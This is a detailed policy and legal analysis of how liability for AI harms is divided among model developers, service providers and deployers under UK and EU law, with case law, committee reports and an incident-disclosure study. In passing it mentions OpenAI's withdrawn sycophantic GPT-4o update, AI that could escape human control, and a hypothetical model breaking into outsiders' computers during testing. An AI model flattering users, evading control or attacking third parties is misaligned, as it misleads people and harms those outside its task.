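In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), a council bought software to administer a local tax. An error in the software overstated the number of taxpayers, so the council set the tax too low and lost about £1.3 million. The contract capped the supplier's liability at £100,000. The courts found the cap unreasonable, partly because the supplier was a large company with £50 million of insurance and the council had few alternatives.

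But in *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), a computer retailer claimed about £5.5 million over a failed software system under a contract that capped damages at roughly £100,000, the price it had paid. The Court of Appeal upheld the cap because both companies were experienced and had negotiated the terms. A small care home that had to accept an online contract looks closer to the council's position than to Watford's. The supplier may find it harder to challenge the model developer's disclaimer, because the 1977 Act often does not apply to international contracts or those governed by foreign law.

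### Sharing the loss between wrongdoers

The home has another way to recover money that does not depend on any promise in the contract. Under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, a company that has compensated someone can ask a court to make others who are liable for the same damage pay a fair share. The court considers how far each was responsible. The home can use the Act even if it settled with the resident out of court, but it normally has two years to claim.

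A contract can restrict this right too, and a widely worded cap probably would. Who bears the loss can then depend on whom the resident chose to sue. Suppose a court would hold the home 30% responsible and the supplier 70%:

| Situation | Home bears | Supplier bears | Developer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract terms on liability | £30,000 | £70,000 | £0 |
| £20,000 cap, and the resident sues the home | £80,000 | £20,000 | £0 |
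| £20,000 cap, and the resident sues the supplier | £30,000 | £70,000 | £0 |
| The home has indemnified the supplier | £100,000 | £0 | £0 |
| No limits, and the court also holds the developer 20% responsible and the supplier 50% | £30,000 | £50,000 | £20,000 |

In the third row the supplier pays the resident £100,000 and recovers £30,000 from the home. The cap does not help the supplier because it limits only what the home can claim.

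The last row applies only if the developer is liable to the resident, which is hard to prove. If the developer is liable, the home can claim a contribution directly from it. The disclaimer that the supplier accepted does not bind the home, because the home has no contract with the developer.

A company can claim contribution only from another company that is also liable to the claimant. If the applicant who scored 58 won a discrimination claim against the retailer in Britain, the software firm would probably not have been liable to her, so the retailer could recover money only under its contract. Under data protection law, however, companies involved in the same unlawful processing can each be liable for all the damage, and the one that pays can recover the others' shares.

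The EU's Product Liability Directive makes companies jointly liable to the injured person, but a manufacturer can agree by contract not to seek reimbursement from a small firm that supplied defective software for its product. US rules vary by state. In California, each defendant pays only its own share of damages for pain and suffering, so an injured person loses part of that compensation if one company is insolvent.

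### Do developers pass on too much?

Existing UK law leaves responsibility with the users of AI rather than its designers, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). In September 2026, the committee concluded that developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to deployers. It found that deployers often have less power and fewer resources, and are not best placed to spot risks or prevent harm. The committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm, which would require new legislation.

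The government had reached a similar view two years earlier. Pinsent Masons quotes its early finding that businesses using AI may be "on the hook" for risks that arise further up the chain and that they cannot fully understand. Trowers & Hamlins, a law firm, calls blaming the supplier "moral outsourcing" and expects courts and regulators to reject it.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce considers companies free to divide risk between them as they wish. Whittaker adds that how negotiations work in practice is a separate question, and refers readers to *Risky Business*, a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI and society. The Future of Life Institute argues that small firms probably lack the power to change a developer's terms. Hooper told the committee that the law leaves businesses to agree the terms of their contracts with each other.

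*Private ordering, generative AI and the platformisation paradigm* (2025), a comparison of AI companies' terms, criticises developers for presenting themselves as neutral intermediaries, much as social networks do. Unlike a social network, which mostly carries what its users write, a language model writes the answer itself.

None of the three large companies that gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights went quite as far as saying that only the deployer controls how it uses a system. Ginny Badanes of Microsoft said that "responsibility follows meaningful control". In her view, responsibility depends on whether the mistake arose in the model, in its deployment, on a platform or from a malicious user. Rob Sherman of Meta declined to say what the law should be, but he thought a court would have to ask who was best placed to guard against the harm, and that several companies would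 usually be involved.

Google's head of human rights, Alexandria Walden, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that each actor's responsibility should depend on the harm. She thought it unreasonable to blame the developer, or even the deployer, if a user got a model to produce forbidden content and then spread it. But the committee had asked her about a case in which West Midlands Police relied on an AI system's account of trouble at a football match that never took place, and the chief constable had stepped down. The system was not Google's, and nobody had suggested that an officer had manipulated it. Baroness Kennedy asked why the companies that make the profit should not be responsible, since that would give them a reason to raise their standards.

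Assigning responsibility by control is sensible, and it would favour developers less than their contracts do. The home would be responsible for its settings, the supplier for its noise filter, and the developer for faults in the training data. Under a standard cap, the home can recover at most £20,000 whether the supplier caused a tenth of the harm or all of it.

Companies can also share control over a model. Microsoft builds some of its Copilot products on other companies' models, and Badanes acknowledged that Microsoft has more control over its own. It still puts the other models through similar checks when it deploys them, so it has some control over both. Brown proposes considering incentives, transparency, accountability and who can act effectively when assigning responsibility, and wants redress to be possible both up and down the chain.

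### When a customer becomes the provider

Article 25 of the AI Act moves the provider's duties from one company to another when the second company changes the product in certain ways. For the uses on the Act's high-risk list, it will apply from December 2027 with the other postponed rules. A company takes over as provider if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market. The two companies may agree by contract to divide the duties differently.
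- It substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The last of these could surprise ordinary deployers. Suppose the retailer, which has never employed a software engineer, cancels its screening service and tells its recruiters to rank applicants with a general chatbot it bought for drafting letters. The retailer may have turned the chatbot into a high-risk system, which it would then need to test, document in a technical file, assess for conformity and register.

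The original provider stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must cooperate with the new one by supplying the necessary information and the technical access and help that the new provider can reasonably expect. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A ban on high-risk uses in a chatbot's terms could therefore leave the retailer with all the provider's duties and no right under Article 25 to the information it needs to fulfil them. This gives chatbot companies a reason to ban such uses even if they do little to enforce the ban.

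The software firm in the original example is in a better position because it set out to sell a high-risk system. Article 25 requires the firm and its component suppliers to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the suppliers will provide. The help must be enough for the firm to comply with the Act, but the agreement must respect trade secrets. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms, which would help small firms that cannot afford to negotiate.

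A company that alters a general-purpose model can also become responsible for it as a model developer. In guidelines published in 2025, the European Commission suggested that this should happen when the alteration takes at least one third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁵. Teaching a model legal vocabulary takes a tiny fraction of that, so the original developer would keep its duties for the model, and the customer would have duties only for the system it built.

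These rules determine who must test and document a system for the authorities, but not who must compensate an injured person. A court might still treat a breach of them as evidence.

### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download, run and change the model. If the alarm supplier used such a model, it might never have dealt with the developer. Most open licences disclaim all warranties and liability. Even if the licence instead capped liability at twelve months' fees, the cap would be zero, because the supplier would have paid no fees.

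The developer also loses most of its control. OpenAI could withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update in about a day, but a developer cannot recall copies that thousands of companies already hold. It can publish a corrected version and a warning, but people may never see them. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed liability and safeguards for irreversible releases among the gaps in UK regulation.

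The companies that adapt and run the model should then bear more responsibility under Microsoft's test of meaningful control. They can examine the model without permission, and Sherman called open models "a glass box instead of a black box", which is only partly right. The resident's expert could run the same model on thousands of quiet voices, which would make the resident's claim easier to prove. But nobody can simply read the billions of numbers that make up the weights, and developers often keep the training data private.

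The developer still decides alone whether to release the model. If it knew of a serious fault and could not recall the model later, it had more reason to test thoroughly before release. A court could consider that in deciding what reasonable care required.

EU law generally places fewer duties on developers of open models. They need not give technical documentation to the AI Office or to companies that build on the model, unless the model carries systemic risk. Article 25 also exempts suppliers of free and open-source components from the written agreement described above, but this exemption does not cover general-purpose models. It is hard to see how a developer could sign agreements with companies that download its model without its knowledge.

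### Causing, contributing and being linked to harm

Under the UN Guiding Principles, a company's responsibility for a harm depends on how it was involved, and contracts cannot change that. A company causes a harm if its own actions are enough to produce it. It contributes if it helps or encourages someone else to produce it. It is directly linked if it does neither but the harm is connected to its products, services or operations through a business relationship. Even if the alarm supplier capped its liability at £20,000, under the Principles it should still help put things right if its untested software contributed to the resident's injury.

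The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses the same scale in its *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, published on 19 February 2026. The guidance is voluntary and has six steps. A company should build responsible conduct into its policies, identify harms, stop or prevent them, track the results, report on what it has done, and provide or cooperate in a remedy where appropriate. Freshfields explains that at the second step, companies should consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, then decide where they stand on the scale.

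Under the OECD's general approach, a contribution must be substantial rather than trivial. It matters how far the company encouraged the harm, whether it could have foreseen it, and whether anything it did reduced the risk. On that basis, the three roles might compare as follows:

| | Causes harm | Contributes to harm | Is only linked to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Its own test submits a false tip to the police about an innocent person | It knows that its model marks down one ethnic group and sells it to hiring firms without telling them | A customer misuses a model that the developer tested well and described honestly |
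| Service provider | It rejects applicants itself, using a biased score | It recommends a cut-off that it never tested, and employers adopt it | An employer adds a discriminatory rule despite the provider's clear warning |
| Deployer | It turns people away under its own unfair rule | It demands a launch date that leaves its supplier no time to test | Its supplier's model depends on badly treated workers abroad |

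A company that contributes to a harm should stop doing so, press the others involved to do the same, and help with the remedy in proportion to its contribution. A developer that is only linked to the harm could use its influence by asking a hiring firm for its test results and cutting off the firm's access if it refuses.

A company's category can change over time. In 2017 advice about banks, the UN human rights office said that a company linked to a harm could come to contribute to it if the company knew about the harm and over time took no reasonable steps to address it. For example, an AI developer might at first be only linked to a hiring firm's discrimination. If the developer then received fifty credible complaints about the firm and kept selling it access, it would be much harder to argue that the developer was still only linked to the harm.

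Sanchez-Graells explains in *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement* that the Principles are also relevant to public and private buyers of AI. A council could not satisfy them by showing that its supplier had promised to follow them.

Walden recommended the Guiding Principles to the committee as a baseline for regulation. Google has therefore endorsed a standard under which a developer can owe a remedy even if its contracts exclude all liability. But the standard is difficult to enforce. A person harmed by a multinational company can complain to a National Contact Point, an office that each of about fifty governments has set up to handle breaches of the OECD's guidelines. The office can mediate and publish its conclusions, but it cannot order the company to pay. *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, published by OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups,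 also argues that the 2026 guidance fails to identify many of the risks AI poses to people and the environment.

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive will require some very large companies to carry out human rights due diligence from July 2029. In 2026 the EU limited the duty to companies with more than 5,000 employees and a turnover above €1.5 billion, and dropped a common EU rule on compensating victims. The duty mainly concerns a company's own operations and its suppliers, so it would cover the workers who label a developer's training data, but probably not the applicants whom the developer's customers reject.

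## Whether new duties and liability would improve testing

Voluntary standards such as the UN Guiding Principles give a careless company little reason to test. Legislators, campaigners and academics have proposed stronger reasons:

| Proposal | How it should improve testing | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before high-risk use | A company cannot sell or use the system until it has shown a regulator convincing test results | The regulator may lack the staff or standards to judge the results |
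| Due diligence duties for every company in the chain | Each company has to look for the faults that only it can see | Companies may write documents without looking hard |
| A general duty to prevent harm | A company that ignored an obvious danger cannot defend itself with a completed checklist | Companies cannot know in advance how much prevention is enough |
| Liability without fault | Testing saves money by preventing claims | Many people never learn that AI harmed them, or cannot prove it |
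| Access for outside testers | People with no product to sell look for faults | Testers see only what the law or the company lets them see |

Approval and due diligence would take effect before the woman who scored 58 applied for the job. Liability would influence the companies only if they expected people like her to find the fault and sue.

### An AI Bill for the UK

The Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new AI Bill in September 2026. UK regulators currently have no power to test AI systems before release or to block a release that poses unacceptable risks. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that the committee made 20 recommendations. It wants companies to get approval before they provide or deploy any system that poses a high risk to human rights. Every company in the chain would also have to carry out due diligence, with the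 work required depending on its role and the seriousness of the risk.

In the hiring example, new duties might require the AI company to test its model for bias and report the results, the software firm to test the finished scorer, and the retailer to find out whom its five-year rule excludes. Dividing the work this way would suit a chain in which each company knows something the others do not. But the New York bias audits suggest that some companies would do as little as the wording allowed.

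The committee also wants a single AI regulator with power to punish companies. It would ban some AI, including software that infers people's emotions and very powerful AI that could escape human control. It suggests the EU's AI Act as a starting point for the due diligence duties. The committee's approval scheme would be stricter than the Act, which lets the makers of hiring software assess their own products.

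The committee proposed putting broad principles in the statute and leaving the details to codes of practice, which are quicker to update, but it did not draft the Bill. Nobody can therefore say yet whether a résumé scorer would need approval or what test results would be good enough.

Approval would also need many specialists. If 2,000 systems a year needed approval and each took one specialist 30 working days, the regulator would need about 270 specialists. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 100. With too few reviewers, good systems would wait for months, or reviewers would approve files they had barely read.

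### The business committee's ten gaps

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concentrated on the most capable models in its November report. It found ten gaps in the UK's framework:

- no definition of acceptable harms and risks
- no legal power to get access to models
- no independent verification of developers' safety claims
- weak controls on training, containment and use inside the company before release
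- no requirement for evidence of safety before release
- no mandatory reporting of incidents
- no power to restrict or halt a release
- weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse
- inadequate liability and redress
- too little protection for whistleblowers

AISI still depends on developers' cooperation and has no power to act if its assessment differs from theirs. A law requiring evidence of safety before a model is sold would put the burden of proof on the developer.

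The same evidence could help an injured person sue, though not the applicant if the law still gave her no claim against the developer.

The committee named five approaches that the UK may need to combine: targeted laws for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for misusing models, and international agreement. It doubts that any of them would work alone. Developers in the United States and China make most of the leading models, and Parliament has little power over a company that publishes a model abroad for anyone to download.

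British workplace safety law suggests how a duty to prevent harm could work. Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, an employer must protect the public from risks its work creates, so far as is reasonably practicable. Prosecutors need only show that people faced a risk. The employer must then prove that it could not reasonably have done more. If Parliament put a similar duty on the alarm supplier, a regulator could act over the missing test before any resident fell. The supplier might fairly complain that "reasonably practicable" does not say how many recordings to test, although employers have worked with the same vague words for fifty years.

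### The UK government's answer so far

In July 2024 the government promised to seek legislation on the most powerful models. It has not yet introduced a Bill.

The UK government's reply to the Joint Committee on Human Rights was due by 14 November 2026. Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), published on 1 December, says the government had still not replied. The government's reply to the business committee is not due until January. The letter's signatories, who include Big Brother Watch and JUSTICE, want a Bill that gives companies duties throughout the life of an AI system and contains no exemptions that weaken people's rights.

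Ministers have said more about security than about human rights. In September the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told the business committee's chair that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament that the country could not rely solely on AI companies to assess their own risks, which is also the main argument for compulsory outside testing. However, the measures he announced were stronger cyber defences, a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents, and a review of how a cyber security Bill could better protect essential services. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported the same month that the government was struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

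On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told senior MPs that the day should mark "the start of a new conversation about AI". He read them a letter in which AISI warned that companies now use AI to build their next models. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Byrne (2026) writes that the prime minister took up many of the principles in the business committee's report. Byrne chairs that committee, so he has an interest in finding that it had influence.

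### The AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make it easier to sue over harm from AI. It would have changed what a claimant has to prove but, unlike the revised Product Liability Directive, would not have made any company liable without fault.

Under the proposal, a court could have ordered the provider or deployer of a high-risk system to disclose evidence about it. If the company refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached the duty of care at issue.

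The proposal would also have made causation easier to prove. If a claimant showed that a company had broken a duty meant to prevent this kind of harm, and that the breach had probably influenced the AI system's output, the court would have presumed that influence unless the company disproved it. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused her loss. A failure to register a system would not have been enough for the presumption, because it is unlikely to affect the output.

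The directive could have covered discrimination and breaches of privacy, which the Product Liability Directive does not cover, wherever national law compensates people for them. If the software firm had ignored the AI Act's accuracy rules, the applicant might not have had to prove that a proper test would have changed her score, but she would still have had to show that the score was the reason she did not get the job.

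In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

The European Parliament debated the question again on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal of the directive "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring it back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said nobody calls a phone charger innovative if it explodes. She wants a new liability law that also covers the development and testing of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, replied that the Act already gives Europe a full set of rules, some of which do not yet apply.

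The Commission takes a similar view. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, has repeatedly said the Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. But Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat who was responsible for the withdrawn directive in Parliament, is among the members who see gaps in the law, so the disagreement is not simply between left and right.

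The phone charger example is a weak argument for another directive, because the Product Liability Directive will already cover injuries from defective software. Van Sparrentak's point about testing is stronger, because product liability generally begins when a company puts a product on the market. It would not help an outsider if an unreleased model broke into their computers during a test.

### The case against new law

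Judges can adapt existing law to new technology without waiting for Parliament. They extended the manufacturer's duty of care from ginger beer to cars, lifts and medicines, and the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects English law to deal with most AI harm in the same way. Courts also have the facts of a case before them, while legislators have to guess how a technology will develop. Anyone writing detailed rules for chatbots in 2022 would have said little about agents that act on their own.

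New duties can also cause deaths by delaying useful systems. Suppose a tool that reads X-rays would catch 40 cancers a year that doctors miss. A nine-month wait for approval would leave about 30 of them undetected. Those patients would probably never know that the tool could have helped them, and none of them would sue, so a regulator would hear much less about harm from delays than about harm from bad tools.

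Approval costs would fall hardest on small companies. A £200,000 application would equal 5% of annual turnover for a software firm with sales of £4 million a year, but a negligible share for a company such as Google. Rules meant to restrain the largest developers could therefore reduce the competition they face.

Liability can even drive away suppliers who did nothing wrong. In the 1980s and 1990s, patients injured by jaw implants sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of material for each one. DuPont won nearly every case but stopped selling materials for permanent implants. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that this liability risk to suppliers greatly reduced innovation in medical implants. A developer that feared claims over every résumé scorer might likewise refuse to sell to hiring firms.

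Nobody yet knows how well the EU's existing rules work, because the main duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 and most member states are late in implementing the Product Liability Directive. If legislators added another set of rules now, they would struggle to tell which ones had helped. Separate British rules could also add to companies' costs. Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reports that technology companies told the Joint Committee on Human Rights they would welcome more consistent standards worldwide.

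These are good reasons to limit approval to a small number of dangerous uses, but less convincing reasons to do nothing. Courts may well adapt negligence law for the care home resident, but probably not for the applicant, whose loss is purely financial. The EU can wait to see how the AI Act works, whereas the UK has no comparable Act. Due diligence need not cause much delay, because a company can test its product while building it.

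### Whether lawsuits lead to better testing

In theory, a company that has to pay for all the harm it causes will run any test that costs less than the harm the test prevents. But whether a company actually runs a test depends on how often injured people win their claims and on what the company can do about a fault it finds.

Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the alarm software has a fault that would cause £1 million of injuries. A £20,000 test would certainly reveal it. If the supplier skips the test, the residents can prove their case only 30% of the time. If it finds the fault and sells the software anyway, the test record helps them win 90% of the time. The supplier's average costs would be:

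| Supplier's choice | If it can fix the fault for £50,000 | If it can only withdraw the product, at a cost of £400,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the test | £60,000 | £60,000 |
| Test, then fix or withdraw | £30,000 | £100,000 |
| Test, then sell anyway | £200,000 | £200,000 |

When the fault is cheap to fix, the threat of lawsuits leads the supplier to test, because testing saves it £30,000 on average. But if the residents could prove their case only 10% of the time, skipping the test would cost the supplier £20,000, so it would not test.

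When the only remedy is to withdraw the product, skipping the test is cheapest even at 30%. Yet testing would be better overall, because spending £100,000 on it would prevent £200,000 of injuries on average.

This second case resembles Ramakrishnan's concern in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that fear of lawsuits can discourage the leading developers from investigating new and poorly understood risks and from disclosing what they find. He finds this especially disturbing because society relies heavily on those developers to discover the risks. He still defends negligence law, but he concludes that liability alone is "in certain respects perverse". He wants government bodies or neutral experts to make sure that developers investigate properly before anyone is hurt.

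One reply is that the law can make skipping tests expensive. If a court presumed fault when a product was untested, and residents then won 90% of the time, skipping the test would cost the supplier £180,000, and testing and withdrawing the product would be cheaper. The AI Liability Directive would have gone some way towards this, as would a change to American negligence law that Ramakrishnan himself proposes. Under his proposal, an injured person could take the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness if a model did something closely comparable to a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly failed to meet legitimate expectations of safety.

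Other scholars, including Gabriel Weil, favour strict liability for advanced AI. Under that rule, a company would have less to gain by not knowing about a fault. But test records could help a claimant, and American courts award punitive damages mainly against companies that knew of a danger, so a developer might still prefer not to know. Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability makes a developer pay for harm to outsiders without rewarding it for benefiting them, and he thinks negligence law takes better account of those benefits.

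Legislators could instead protect companies that report honestly. Under a 2005 US law, hospitals can send analyses of their own mistakes to specialist safety organisations, and patients generally cannot use those analyses in court, though they can still use their medical records. A similar rule for AI might encourage developers to look for faults, but it would take evidence away from injured people. It would be easier to justify if developers also had to give their findings to a regulator and to the companies that use the model.

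OpenAI and Anthropic both published detailed accounts of their failures in 2026 while facing lawsuits, so the fear of being sued has not stopped all disclosure. But outsiders don't know how much developers hold back, because they cannot see what the companies left out or which tests they decided not to run.

Legal pressure sometimes changes products. Facebook shut down its face recognition system in November 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. The driverless car company Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) lists both among the changes that followed pressure from regulators, courts or the press. Two examples cannot show how often this happens, and Facebook dropped its product rather than testing it better.

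### The study of 1,901 incidents

Allmendinger and colleagues also investigated whether companies warn investors about the kinds of harm their AI later causes. Companies listed in the United States must disclose risks that could matter to investors, and can be liable for misleading statements. If companies reliably lost money when their AI harmed people, those harms should appear in the warnings.

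The researchers gathered 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. They used two language models to sort the incidents and the warnings in the filings into the same 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or false information. A person checked samples of the results and largely agreed. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had made suitable filings both before and after the event.

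| When the company disclosed that type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |

Filings covered 67% of system failures, in which AI makes errors, breaks down or comes under attack, but only 2% of harms to society as a whole, such as damage to the news media, disinformation and concentrated power. Fewer than half of the discrimination and privacy incidents were of a type that the company had disclosed. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of all incidents.

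The researchers counted even a vague sentence about the right type of risk as disclosure. When they also accepted a warning about any other AI harm, 26% of the incidents still had no disclosure that covered them.

Companies that provided AI systems had disclosed more than companies that used them:

| Company's role in the incident | Share of incidents whose type of risk it had already disclosed |
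|---|---|
| Provided the system | 58% |
| Provided and deployed it | 38% |
| Only deployed it | 24% |

This gap fits the idea that companies disclose the risks they expect to pay for, since a provider's main product may depend on AI. But the companies also differed in other ways. Tesla, which sells cars with driver assistance, had already disclosed the type of risk in 93% of its incidents. The researchers suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about defective products instead. The figures are also weak evidence about developers of general-purpose models, because the main analysis linked an incident to whoever provided or deployed the finished system, not to the maker of a model inside it.

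The study does not measure testing. A company could test thoroughly without telling investors, or copy a rival's warning without doing any tests. The researchers also did not observe what each incident cost, so they cannot tell whether companies left out social harms because those harms cost them nothing or because they hid the cost. The sample excludes companies that did not file with the US regulator, including OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any company in the study except Google's owner, Alphabet.

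Disclosure has also improved without a new liability law. In 2022, 68% of incidents involved a type of risk that the company never disclosed. That share fell to 26% in the first half of 2026. Disclosure of many types of risk rose together after the release of ChatGPT, so the researchers suspect a common cause rather than any single regulation. Disclosure of social harms did not improve, and 96% of them have gone undisclosed since 2024.

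The researchers conclude that authorities should fine companies for harms that would otherwise cost them nothing. They did not test this, though their results are consistent with it. At most, the results are evidence against relying on investors to demand better tests. Shareholders have little reason to care about a harm that is spread across millions of people, and each person's claim may be too small to be worth bringing.

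There is better evidence that publishing results changes behaviour. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research that found fewer injuries at American mines after their owners had to include safety records in financial reports. They also cite Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini's study of face analysis software. In 2018 an outside audit had named IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii as sellers of software that often mistook the sex of darker-skinned women. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test later that year, the three companies' error rates for these women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Software from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misidentified the sex of 31% and 23% of them, respectively.

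The audit covered only five companies, and the three that improved might have done so anyway. But it required no injured claimant or proof of causation. The auditors could test the software because the companies sold it to almost anyone. The firm that scored the applicant 58 sells only to employers, so outsiders could not audit its scorer the same way unless the firm agreed or the law gave them access.
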